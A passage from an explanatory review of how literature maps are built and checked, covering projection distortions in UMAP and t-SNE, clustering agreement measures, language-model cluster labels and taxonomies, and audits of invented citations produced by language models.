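Chari and Pachter calculated from a theorem on linear projections that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. They also found some groups of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart, and UMAP scattered both kinds across the picture in the same way. To show how little the overall shape means, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did.

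Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that both measures assess distances, which UMAP and t-SNE are not designed to preserve. When they instead predicted each cell's type from its neighbours in the picture, they were right for more than 90% of cells with UMAP and t-SNE and for less than 62% with the elephant. Fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours remained so in the picture, but the new neighbours tended to be of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering and could have biased the comparison, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types, and UMAP and t-SNE again kept the types apart.

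The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the pictures distort distances, advise against measuring anything in them, and recommend confirming any finding in the original data. They still defend using the pictures to form hypotheses, which Chari and Pachter consider counterproductive.

A more important issue for literature maps is that the mapmaker usually doesn't know the field's topics in advance and wants to infer them from islands in the picture. Lause and colleagues instead started with known types and showed that UMAP keeps them together. Mathematicians have proved something similar for t-SNE. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), under certain conditions, well-separated clusters in the original data are sure to appear as well-separated clusters in the picture. None of these results guarantees that an island was a separate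 group before projection.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP pictures of real single-cell data and of an "impostor", a dataset whose points are all almost equally far from one another. The clusters were in different places, but the two pictures were otherwise much the same. UMAP's weights help to explain this, since neighbours at distances of 1.000, 1.001 and 1.002 would also get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. A reader therefore can't tell from the clusters in a UMAP picture whether the groups are far apart or barely distinguishable. When the researchers made tiny changes to 200 points that were all equally far apart, UMAP produced very different pictures.

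A picture is also a poor check on clusters if both come from the same calculation. Chari and Pachter note that common single-cell software uses the same nearest-neighbour graph for clustering and projection, so the islands in the picture will tend to match the clusters even if the graph misrepresents the data. For the life cycle assessment map, HDBSCAN was run on UMAP coordinates, so a gap that UMAP had exaggerated could become a cluster boundary. Silhouette scores have the same weakness when they are computed from the picture. Lause and colleagues found much higher scores in the UMAP and t-SNE pictures than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in very many dimensions are uninformative, which may be right, but a mapmaker who reports only the score from the picture hasn't shown that the clusters are separate in the original data.

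### Two sensible groupings that disagree

To compare two groupings, analysts often use the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of texts. If *S* is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, *A* and *B* are the numbers of pairs that are together in each, and *T* is the number of all pairs, then

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E)

where E = A × B/T is the value of *S* to expect by chance and M = (A + B)/2 is the value it would have if the groupings were identical.

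Suppose a small field has eight papers. Papers 1 to 4 study how a model computes its answers, and papers 5 to 8 only test its behaviour. Papers 1, 2, 5 and 6 are about deception, and papers 3, 4, 7 and 8 are about dangerous knowledge. Grouping the papers by method gives {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, while grouping them by aim gives {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 7, 8}.

There are 28 pairs in all. Each grouping has two groups of four, and a group of four contains 6 pairs, so A and B are both 12. Only four pairs are together in both groupings: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8. The expected number is 12 × 12/28 = 5.14, so

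ARI = (4 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) = −0.17.

These two groupings agree slightly less than two random groupings of the same sizes would on average, yet someone who knew the field would accept either. A low ARI between a map and a specialist's list may only mean that the map sorted papers by method and the specialist by aim. Because the field has both divisions, averaging the two groupings would not help, but a map could give each paper two labels or let groups overlap.

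The index is also sensitive to single papers when a corpus is small. If only paper 4 moves from the first method group to the second, the ARI between the old and new groupings falls from 1 to 0.49, because the move changes whether seven of the 28 pairs of papers are grouped together.

Analysts sometimes use the ARI to choose the number of clusters. *An Analysis of the Abstracts Presented at the Annual Meetings* grouped abstracts from the Society for Neuroscience into ten clusters because that number agreed best with the society's eight themes. This is a sensible way to make a map that people at the society will recognise, but the agreement is not independent evidence that the clusters are right, because the researchers used it to choose them.

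### Several methods on one corpus

Running different methods on the same papers shows how much a map owes to the method. Šubelj, van Eck and Waltman (2016), in *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations*, compared 30 ways of clustering citation networks. Their four networks ranged from 1,998 papers on scientometrics, the statistical study of science, to 11 million papers from all fields, though they could not run the slower methods on the largest. These are some of the results for 32,628 papers in library and information science:

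| Method | Clusters | Citation links inside clusters | Difference between two runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Louvain | 488 | 84.5% | 0.19 |
| Infomap | 1,871 | 61.5% | 0.13 |
| OSLOM | 1,914 | 45.9% | 0.36 |
| Graclus | 2,175 | 29.2% | 0.42 |
| Links | 2,933 | 78.0% | 0.05 |
| COPRA | 3,826 | 84.9% | 0.22 |

The last column measures how much knowing a paper's cluster in one run leaves unknown about its cluster in another, on a scale where 0 means that the runs are identical. The number of clusters varies almost eightfold on exactly the same citations. (Graclus needs a preset number, so its 2,175 was the team's choice.)

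Links has the best score in the last column, and its clusters stayed almost the same even after the team randomly rewired 30% of the citation links, which ought to damage any real structure. This happened because Links put almost all the papers into one giant cluster. Two runs that both group nearly everything together will always produce similar clusters, so a stability score means little without the cluster sizes.

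Two of the researchers, both specialists in scientometrics, then looked at how each method had divided their own field. A method called BPA put 3,808 papers, essentially the whole field, in one cluster, which would suit someone looking for subfields but not someone looking for topics. A version of Graclus split work on the h-index, a measure of researchers' citation impact, across four clusters, three of them nearly indistinguishable in subject. The two specialists liked Infomap and a closely related method best, but even with these, often about a quarter of the papers in clusters of fewer than 100 were only weakly connected to the main topic.

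Louvain had the highest modularity of the methods in the table, 0.73 against 0.60 for Infomap. But when the specialists examined a version of Louvain tuned to give smaller clusters, they found several large clusters with no recognisable topic. In some of these, many of the papers shared a country or region, such as China or Africa. Two people's joint opinion is limited evidence, but it suggests that a method can do well on a mathematical criterion and still miss the topics a specialist would look for.

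Several bibliometric teams applied their preferred methods to the same set of 111,616 astronomy and astrophysics papers, published in 59 journals from 2003 to 2010. In *Comparison of Topic Extraction Approaches and Their Results*, Velden, Boyack and colleagues compared eight of the resulting maps, which had between 11 and 555 topics. They did not choose a best map, because they assumed that the field could have several equally valid divisions. One of the teams, van Eck and Waltman (2017), produced anything from 22 to more than 400 clusters by changing the resolution, in *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer*.

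Velden and colleagues measured agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. It isn't corrected for chance, so its values can't be compared with ARI values. The median for pairs of maps was 0.36. The highest value, 0.63, was for two maps that used the same citation network but different algorithms. Two other maps both used the Louvain algorithm and bibliographic coupling, but one also used the papers' wording, and the two were not very similar. The choice of what counts as a connection between papers seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

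Some groups of papers stayed together under every method. The 13 largest contained 23,217 papers, about 21% of the corpus, and a reader could treat these as the most dependable parts of the maps. Elsewhere the methods disagreed for understandable reasons. Two maps separated work on inflation (the rapid expansion of the early universe) from work on dark energy (which physicists associate with the universe's expansion today), while the other maps merged them. The phenomena are distinct, but some theories connect them.

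The astrophysics comparison also found a large topic that is barely visible in citations. Two of the maps that relied only on direct citations left out about 9,000 papers with no connection to the main network. Two maps that also used words put most of these papers, around 6,300 in one and 7,800 in the other, into a single topic that seems to be about space missions. Papers on that topic rarely cite one another. Forum posts without formal references could drop out of a citation map of AI safety in the same way.

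Maps based on text similarity can also leave papers out. *Clustering More than Two Million Biomedical Publications* compares nine ways of measuring similarity between texts. The nine resulting maps covered between 83% and almost 100% of the papers and grouped them into 21,388 to 29,941 clusters.

These comparisons predate today's language-model embeddings. In *Mapping the Web of Science*, Kunt, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) applied two such embedding models to a random sample of 48,076 records from a database of 56 million. After cleaning, 41,901 records remained in the sample. They calculated the centre of each of the database's 255 existing subjects, without clustering the papers, and plotted these centres on a plane. The natural sciences, social sciences and humanities each formed a large connected cloud.

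They also tested whether papers with similar embeddings are close in the citation network. For 100,000 random pairs of papers, they compared the distance between the embeddings with the number of citation links on the shortest path between the papers. The correlation was 0.46 for one model and 0.34 for the other, so a straight-line relationship would account for only about 21% and 11% of the variation. Words and citations therefore carry partly different information across science as a whole. But most random pairs from all of science are unrelated, and clustering depends mainly on close pairs, so these correlations don't measure how much words and citations would disagree about the topics within one field.

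### Testing a map before trusting it

A mapmaker can check for some of these problems by drawing many random samples, each with 80% of the texts, clustering every sample, and calculating the ARI for the texts that two samples share. This takes little more than extra computing time. If the groups change a lot, they depend on a handful of texts and should not be used to describe the field. Stable groups may still be arbitrary. For example, when *k* is 2, random samples of the numbers from 1 to 12 will nearly always split somewhere near the middle, even though the numbers are evenly spaced and have no natural groups.

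Changing the random seed is a narrower test, which checks only whether the algorithm's random choices affect the groups. The two three-group results for the numbers 1 to 12, which differed only in their starting centres, have an ARI of 0.51. A mapmaker who fixed the seed would miss this difference, and a method without random steps passes the test automatically. Changing the embedding model is a more demanding test, because models often differ in which papers they place close together, as Treny Ortega found. A group that appears under several models is less likely to be a quirk of one, though all the models could place papers together because of the same stock phrases.

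To test whether there are any groups at all, the mapmaker needs to compare the corpus with data that has none. A simple way to make such data is to shuffle the values of each embedding dimension separately among the texts, which keeps each dimension's range but breaks its relationship to the others. The mapmaker then runs the whole procedure, including UMAP, on perhaps 99 shuffled versions. If the real data were no different from the shuffled data, the real corpus would have a higher silhouette than all 99 only about once in 100 times.

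This rules out complete disorder, which is an implausible description of a literature anyway. Suppose the texts lie evenly along a diagonal line, from highly theoretical to highly practical. Shuffling scatters them over a square, and the line will usually score higher than the square even though it has no groups. A better comparison would use artificial points with the same overall spread and correlations as the real embeddings but no gaps. For a citation network, the equivalent is to rewire the links at random while keeping each paper's number of links. If a map's modularity is no higher than that of the rewired networks, it is not evidence of communities.

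Agreement between text clusters and citation clusters is more persuasive, because word choices and reference choices can mislead in different ways. The two are not always independent, though. The most similar maps in the astrophysics project included some based on words and some on citations, but the word-based ones also used the papers' references. SPECTER, the embedding model behind the 2022 alignment map, learned from citations, so its clusters would partly agree with citation clusters for that reason alone. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since the words may reflect a shared method while the citations reflect a shared aim, as in the example of the eight papers.

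A grouping could pass all of these tests and still have little to do with topics. Forum posts tend to be informal and often use the first person, while abstracts follow a formula, and an embedding model may encode that difference in style more strongly than differences in subject. The resulting grouping would be stable under resampling and new seeds and score much better than shuffled data. It might well match the citations too, because people who write on forums often cite each other.

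The mapmaker can look for this by comparing the clusters with the texts' sources. Suppose a corpus has 50 papers and 50 posts, and one of its two clusters has 45 papers and 5 posts while the other has 5 papers and 45 posts. The ARI between clusters and sources is 0.64, which is high enough to cast doubt on labelling the clusters as topics. The labels could still be right, because researchers may publish papers on one topic and posts on another. Clustering the papers and the posts separately would help to test this. If the same two topics appear within each source, the subject matter probably plays a part, but if they disappear, the original clusters mostly reflect where the texts were published.

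## Experiments on cluster labels and descriptions written by language models

A language model can usually find a phrase that covers any group of texts, so it can give a plausible topic name even to a cluster of forum posts that share little except an informal style. How well the name fits depends on which texts the model reads and how the mapmaker words the prompt.

### How a cluster gets its name

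Language models usually label a cluster after reading only some of its papers. Mensikova and colleagues supplied only the strongest members of each cluster, while *Real Deep Research* drew papers at random. If 20% of a cluster's papers deal with a second topic, ten papers drawn at random will miss that topic about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten papers chosen for being typical of the cluster may miss it every time, and the label would then fit most of the cluster but leave out a fifth of it.

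The prompt can add to the problem. In a May 2026 study, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez instructed a model to write "one coherent academic description" for each cluster and to "identify the main research theme". They gave it no option to answer that a cluster had no main theme, and a model without that option can always choose a broader term. If a cluster held six papers on deception by language models and six on export controls for chips, "Oversight and Governance of Advanced AI" would cover all twelve, and a reader would probably take it for a real topic. It would also cover hundreds of papers in other clusters. A check of a label should therefore include papers from outside the cluster, to see whether the label wrongly fits them too.

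A mapmaker could also mix random groups of papers in with the real clusters and allow the model to reply "no common topic". If the model names the random groups as often as it names the clusters, its names are no evidence that the papers in a cluster share a topic.

### Six ways to divide the work

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested how much of a map a language model can make by itself. They started from 100 published reviews whose authors had grouped papers by bibliographic coupling and described each group. They copied the search query and the descriptions from each review, reran the query, and clustered the resulting papers with the Louvain algorithm. The median corpus had 492 papers, and the median number of clusters was five. The most common subjects were innovation, digital technology, marketing, finance and sustainability, so the evidence comes mainly from business and management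 research.

They then had a model write descriptions through six pipelines:

- **Blind:** the model received only the search query and the number of clusters.
- **Corpus:** it also received the titles and abstracts of all the papers, and had to form the clusters itself.
- **Corpus-select:** it first picked up to ten papers for each cluster it had formed, then wrote from those.
- **Labeled:** it received all the papers already sorted into the Louvain clusters, and only had to describe them.
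- **Labeled-select:** it picked up to ten papers from each Louvain cluster, then wrote from those.
- **Ranked:** it received only the ten papers with the strongest links in each Louvain cluster.

The study uses five kinds of measure. The first, BERTScore, uses word embeddings to compare the descriptions with those in the published reviews. The second, coverage, is the average similarity between each sentence in the corpus and the most similar sentence in the descriptions.

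The third measure shows whether the descriptions preserve the clusters. An embedding model compares each paper with all the descriptions, and the paper goes to the closest one. The ARI then measures how far this grouping agrees with the Louvain clusters. A vague description attracts papers from other clusters and lowers the score. The researchers also calculated the silhouette of the new grouping. The fourth measure is its modularity in the citation network, and the fifth concerns references. These are the median results, with a second analysis that clustered papers by direct citations in the last column:

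| Descriptions | Coverage | ARI (coupling) | Modularity (coupling) | ARI (direct citations) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind | 0.408 | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Corpus | 0.408 | 0.076 | 0.155 | 0.133 |
| Corpus-select | 0.429 | 0.077 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Labeled | 0.447 | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.325 |
| Labeled-select | 0.433 | 0.150 | 0.172 | 0.298 |
| Ranked | 0.435 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.333 |
| Human | 0.432 | 0.046 | 0.086 | not tested |

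Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that algorithms should form the clusters and language models should describe them. This seems sensible for someone who wants descriptions that match citation clusters, but the comparison is an uneven test of whether models can organise a literature. The model in the Labeled pipeline had the Louvain clusters in its input. In the Corpus pipeline, it had titles and abstracts but no reference lists, and the Louvain clusters depend entirely on references. The model could have sorted the papers sensibly by subject and still had a low ARI, since words and citations often group papers differently.

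The human score of 0.046 is even easier to misread. The human descriptions refer to clusters found in the reviews' original corpora, but the experiment tested them against new clusters in rebuilt corpora, which may differ from the originals. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez call their results evidence of "structural fidelity" and say that higher scores for machine descriptions do not mean greater insight.

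Even the best pipeline had a median ARI of 0.183 for bibliographic coupling. The descriptions may be too similar to one another, or the embedding model may be bad at matching papers to them. To find out, one could replace each description with the average embedding of its cluster's papers and recalculate the ARI. If the result were also about 0.2, the descriptions would be doing about as well as this test allows.

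BERTScore hardly separates good maps from bad ones. All six pipelines scored above 0.8, including Blind, in which the model never saw the corpus. A description can evidently resemble a specialist's in content and tone without showing which papers belong in which cluster.

Coverage has a different weakness in that it doesn't penalize false claims. It uses only the best match for each sentence in the corpus, so adding a sentence to a description can raise the score but never lower it. The study's measure of how well descriptions reflect the abstracts they cite has the same weakness. It can detect omissions from the sources, but not claims the sources don't support. Corpus-select and Ranked did best on this measure, and Corpus did worst.

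The researchers repeated parts of the experiment on 20 of the reviews. The pipelines with ready-made clusters kept their general advantage when the team changed the prompts, allowed up to 40 papers per cluster, or replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order among those pipelines was less stable. With GPT-5.4, Labeled had a median ARI of 0.166 and Ranked had 0.130, but with Gemini both had 0.176. The comparison with people was even less stable. Human descriptions had the best coverage for 25% of the corpora under one embedding model and for 50% under another, for the same texts.

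The results for direct citations probably come from about 20 corpora too, since every pipeline's share of wins is a multiple of 5%. Ranked and Labeled did about equally well with direct citations. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez suggest that a few central papers can represent a citation cluster, while coupling clusters have broader themes and need more papers. That is plausible, but they also worded the prompts differently. They asked for what distinguished each cluster from the others only in the prompt for Ranked, and those details help a program match papers to the right description.

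### References and human ratings in the same study

The prompt for the Blind pipeline asked the model for up to ten references per cluster from memory and told it not to invent any if it was uncertain. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications. Many matched a real paper by title alone. Fewer matched when the year also had to agree, and fewer still when the first author's surname had to agree too.

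The title check required a similarity of only 80 out of 100, so some matches may have been to different papers with similar titles. The strictest check could reject a usable reference, for example if the model gave the year of a preprint and the catalogue gave the year of the journal version. The true share of usable references probably lies between the two results. The other pipelines avoided most of this problem because the model had to cite papers by their number in the supplied list, which a program can check.

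Two evaluators also compared the pipelines' descriptions of 25 clusters from five reviews with each other and with the human descriptions, judging coherence, specificity, faithfulness to the evidence and usefulness. Both thought Ranked was the best of the pipelines with ready-made clusters, with Labeled slightly ahead of Labeled-select. They placed the human descriptions below these three and above Blind, which they marked down for its invented references.

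This test is more relevant to a map's readers than BERTScore, but it is very small. The paper reports neither its scores nor whether the evaluators knew which descriptions people had written. Readers may also like a description for its style. Ranked was the only pipeline whose prompt specified "one dense academic paragraph or two short paragraphs" and at least three cited papers per cluster.

### Finding the intruder

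People can test whether a group is coherent without first agreeing on the correct groups. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models. A participant sees the most probable words of a topic mixed with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and tries to pick out the intruder. In one example, the words are "painting", "paintings", "casualties", "painter", "literary" and "poems", and most people would pick "casualties". If participants find the intruder much more often than one time in six, the other five words probably belong to a recognisable topic.

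Chang and colleagues also ran a topic-intrusion test, in which people saw a document's title and an excerpt and had to spot the topic that did not belong. According to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), models that gave the texts a higher likelihood had less coherent topics, although higher likelihood was then the usual mathematical sign of a good model.

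Later researchers wanted a cheaper substitute for human participants, and many settled on a score called normalised pointwise mutual information. For two words *a* and *b*, it is

NPMI = ln[P(a,b)/(P(a) × P(b))] / −ln P(a,b)

where P(a) is the share of short passages that contain *a*, and P(a,b) is the share that contain both words. If each word appears in 10% of passages, they should appear together in 1% by chance, and the score is then 0. If they appear together in 5%, it is ln 5/−ln 0.05 = 0.54. If they only ever appear together, it is 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

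Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced newer topic models based on neural networks. All of them claimed more coherent topics, but none had tested this systematically with people. Hoyle and colleagues then trained one older model and two neural ones on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles, and had at least 15 paid participants judge each topic. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automated measure of coherence. Participants also correctly picked out the intruder words more often in that model's topics, but they rated the older model's topics higher. Even with the best automated score, about a fifth of the differences that were significant by that score did not appear in the human judgements.

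This is partly because topics with a high NPMI often contain obscure words. Participants said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for two of the models, but in only 70% for the model with the best automated score. The human test had a similar problem. One topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", which come from property listings, and only 23% of participants found its intruder. The topic matched a real type of article, but people who had not seen the corpus couldn't tell. In AI safety, participants would need to know the field, or they would fail to find the intruder in good clusters with words such as "corrigibility" (the willingness of an AI system to accept correction).

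The test also works with whole texts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used TopicGPT, which forms topics with a language model, to sort summaries of people's chats with AI companions and descriptions of the chats' effects. When shown five texts from one topic and one from another, people found the intruder in 93% to 98% of cases and agreed closely with one another. Chat summaries are probably easier to sort than research papers, but the result shows that a language model can form groups that people find coherent.

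An intrusion test can still miss a false boundary. Suppose a map has ten clusters, and two of them are arbitrary halves of a single topic. If the intruders for each cluster are chosen at random from the other nine, an intruder for one half will come from the other half only one time in nine. People can only guess in those cases, but if they find all the remaining intruders, their overall success rate will still be about 98%. To test a boundary, the mapmaker should take intruders from the nearest cluster.

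Language models can take the intruder test in place of people. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) tested whether individual dimensions of word embeddings have a meaning by asking GPT-3.5 to find the intruder in groups of five words. The results were consistent with those of three human annotators. The researchers asked every question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, because a random order had caused problems. A mapmaker who uses a model to judge clusters should rotate the texts in the same way. A similar average success rate would not be enough to show that the model can replace people, since the two might fail on different clusters.

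### Comparing machine-made taxonomies with expert ones

Many readers want a map in which broad areas contain narrower topics. Hsu, Bransom and colleagues (2024), in *CHIME*, used language models to build such hierarchies from sets of scientific studies, and called the first results "promising yet imperfect". They then used human feedback to train a second model that corrected the placement of studies. This improved placement by 12.6 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. This large gain suggests that many of the original errors were studies in the wrong category.

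Newer benchmarks use taxonomies from published surveys as the standard. *TaxoAlign* (2025) has 460 of them, with about 131 references each. A program extracted the taxonomies, and the researchers checked its output against ten they had annotated by hand. The program recovered 94% of the hand-annotated paths from a category to the top of the tree, but 16% of the paths it extracted were wrong because it mistook some general section headings for categories. A model tested against such a standard can therefore lose points for leaving out a section heading that isn't a topic.

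In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had people transcribe the taxonomies instead. The benchmark contains 72 highly cited surveys on language models and 3,815 of the papers they cite. Its subject is closer to AI safety than business research is, though the surveys cover language models in general.

In the first test, seven commercial research agents received only a survey's topic. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers cited by the experts who wrote the survey. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25%. The experts could have cited other good papers, so some of the missing ones may not matter much. But a map that starts from such a search would lack most of the papers the experts chose.

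In the second test, the models received the right papers and only had to organise them. These are the results at the lowest reasoning setting:

| Source of the taxonomy | ARI with expert | Categories | Categories with one paper | Levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.35 | 15.9 | 21% | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.33 | 16.2 | 16% | 3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.31 | 12.9 | 11% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.30 | 18.4 | 28% | 3.2 |
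| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.30 | 18.5 | 23% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 11.0 | 5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.22 | 28.3 | 44% | 3.6 |
| Expert | 1 | 14.0 | 17% | 4.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made twice as many categories as the experts, and nearly half of its categories held a single paper. Papers it put in the same category usually shared an expert category too, but it split the experts' categories into many small ones. A reader could trust that two papers in the same machine category were related, but could not use the number of categories to judge how many topics the field has.

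More instructions and more text did not reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the older GPT-5 to use as many levels as the experts, it used that many, but its ARI fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and two thirds of its categories held one paper. Specifying the number of categories worked better and raised the ARI from 0.13 to 0.21 on 15 surveys, but someone mapping a new field doesn't know the number of categories in advance. Adding machine-written summaries to the abstracts lowered the ARI for most models, and a higher reasoning setting raised it for three of eight models.

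People did not clearly do better than an ARI of 0.35. Two people who knew the field, at least one of them presumably a graduate student, organised the papers from ten of the surveys. One person's groupings had an ARI of 0.70 with the published taxonomies, the other's had 0.23, and the ARI between the two people's groupings was also 0.23. The models averaged 0.36 on the same surveys. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ARI with a single expert taxonomy can't show whether a model organises papers worse than a person.

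They rely more on a measure that compares the chain of category names above each paper in the two trees. If *J* is the total mismatch between the chains, the paper's score is 1/(1 + *J*), and a missing level adds 1 to *J*. A tree with one level too few therefore scores at most 0.5 for a paper, even if all its other names match exactly. The two people averaged 54% on this measure, while the models scored between 27% and 30% on the same surveys, about the same as a list with no organisation.

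After Zhang and colleagues adjusted the measure for the number of levels, the people and a leading model still differed by 13 percentage points. But on the adjusted measure, a tree with the expert's category names and randomly placed papers scored 77%, while the people scored 54%. The measure depends mostly on whether someone chose the same names as the expert, and depends little on whether the papers are in the right place.

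The human results also call for caution. The paper prints one annotator's tree next to the expert's, and both put all 33 papers shown into the same groups. The group names are mostly near-synonyms, such as "Tool Development" for "Tool Creation". Both trees even have a survey of knowledge-graph embeddings as the only paper under long-term memory for AI agents, which is not an obvious place for it. The annotators were told not to look up the surveys that the expert trees came from and to flag any they remembered, but this much agreement is hard to explain if the annotator did not know the published tree. If the annotator did know it, the measured advantage of people over models is too large.

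Models may also have known some of the answers. The surveys average 354 citations, so their taxonomies were probably in the training data of many models. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering, reduces this risk by using only papers published from January 2024 to October 2025. It narrows 9,456 search results to 131 papers from leading conferences and journals before manual screening. A benchmark for AI safety would need the same precaution, since the field's best-known surveys are online in full.

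Some researchers have language models grade the trees. In the "human evaluation" for *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025), three of the six reviewers were language models. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, against human experts on 190 trees. Agreement was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so GPT-4o can probably stand in for people on this task.

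GPT-4o's grades still differ little between systems. It gave an average of 2.55 out of 5 to the trees by o3, which had found only a fifth of the papers, and 2.52 to those by GPT-5, which had received all of them. GPT-4o compared only the categories, not the papers in them. A model that already knows a subject can write a reasonable list of categories from very few papers, much as the model in the Blind pipeline wrote descriptions that resembled human ones.

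Agreement between models is also weak confirmation. On the ten surveys that two people also organised, the models had an average ARI of 0.46 with one another and 0.36 with the experts, while the two people had an average of 0.23 with each other. Models from seven families tended to produce the same shallow trees.

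## Audits of invented and faulty citations

References are the easiest part of a literature map to check, because whether a cited paper exists leaves much less room for reasonable disagreement than how to divide a field into topics. Several teams have recently audited the references in scientific papers on a large scale. None audited maps of AI safety, but some covered machine-learning conferences that publish part of the field's work. Their findings matter to anyone who builds a map from published reference lists, and even more to anyone who lets a language model write the references.

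### Four faults and how to find them

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example of an invented citation from a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The paper cites "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2", which does not exist, and apparently attributes it to Neel Nanda, who did write about mechanistic interpretability around that time.

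A citation to a real work can also contain errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that the academic search engines Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both listed an OpenAI paper on safe exploration without its first author, Alex Ray, so anyone who copied either entry would repeat the error.

Three entries in the *Shallow review* give a false title with a working link. A reader who only clicks the link will see a real page and may not compare its title with the one cited.

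A claim is unsupported when the cited work is real and every detail of the reference is correct, but the work doesn't show what it is cited for. For example, a paper might report that a training method made two models flatter users less often, and a map might cite it for the statement that the method stops models from flattering users.

A title search exposes most invented works. A checker has to compare every field of the citation with the original to find wrong details, look at the linked page to find a false title, and read the paper to find an unsupported claim.

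### Why models invent references, and what retrieval changes

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. References follow strict patterns, so a model that hasn't memorised a paper can still produce a likely surname, likely title words and a likely journal. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine one such reference, to a nonexistent review of single-session mental health treatments. The first author listed in the reference works on that subject and had published with the listed co-authors. The volume and page numbers suit the journal and year, and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) begins like the journal's real ones.

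If models cite from memory, they should do best on famous papers and worst on recent ones. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found both patterns when they asked 13 models for references in computer science. The real papers that the models cited repeatedly were well known, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a network for analysing images. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, which is after most of the models' training data ended. This is a problem for AI safety because so much of its literature is recent.

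With retrieval, a program searches a database and gives the model the records it finds, so the model can copy a reference instead of composing one. It is even safer if the model returns only a record's number and the program prints the details, because invented works and wrong details can then enter only if they are already in the database. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used a similar design in five of their six pipelines.

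Retrieval doesn't prevent unsupported claims, because the model still writes the sentence that cites the reference. It may overstate the result, confuse two similar records, or rely on an abstract that leaves out a qualification in the full text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe this fault as more common than invented works and harder to detect. They may well be right, but their audit, like most others, checks only for titles that don't exist.

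### Tests of models asked for references

Xu and colleagues asked each model for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. They extracted 331,809 references, looked them up in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), Google Scholar and a general web search, and found that 50.3% were invalid. Error rates ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. The team then examined 400 of the references it had counted as invalid and confirmed that 392 were.

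The share of invalid references also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 29% for computation and language and 80% for digital libraries, a field that partly covers literature mapping.

These rates are probably higher than a careful user would see. The prompt required a fixed number of references, so a model that could produce only six good references still had to list ten. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

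More surprisingly, switching on online search made no consistent difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the models' knowledge of publications. But they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so the test can't separate their effects, and a model with search may still write from memory. Their result is a reason to restrict a model to the records it retrieves, since giving it a search tool may not be enough.

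Real references can also contain errors. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health, with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% were invented, and 45% of the real ones had errors, often in the DOI. About 44% of the references (0.8 × 0.55) were therefore both real and correct.

### Estimating invented references across science

Authors usually check at least some of what a model gives them, so published papers contain far fewer false references. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how many were false. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science working papers) and PubMed Central (biomedical articles).

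A search for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% unmatched. A language model then removed references that didn't seem to be academic works, which cut the figure to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again more carefully lowered it to 1.54%. The last step was to look up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

Some references still had no match, but this was also true before anyone used language models. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level. If 10 in 1,000 references had no match before 2023 and 14 in 1,000 have none now, the method attributes four in 1,000 to hallucination, without identifying which ones. Errors that stay constant over time, such as badly extracted titles, cancel out, but changes in citing habits can distort the estimate. If authors now cite more obscure reports that the databases lack, the method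 will count some of these as hallucinated.

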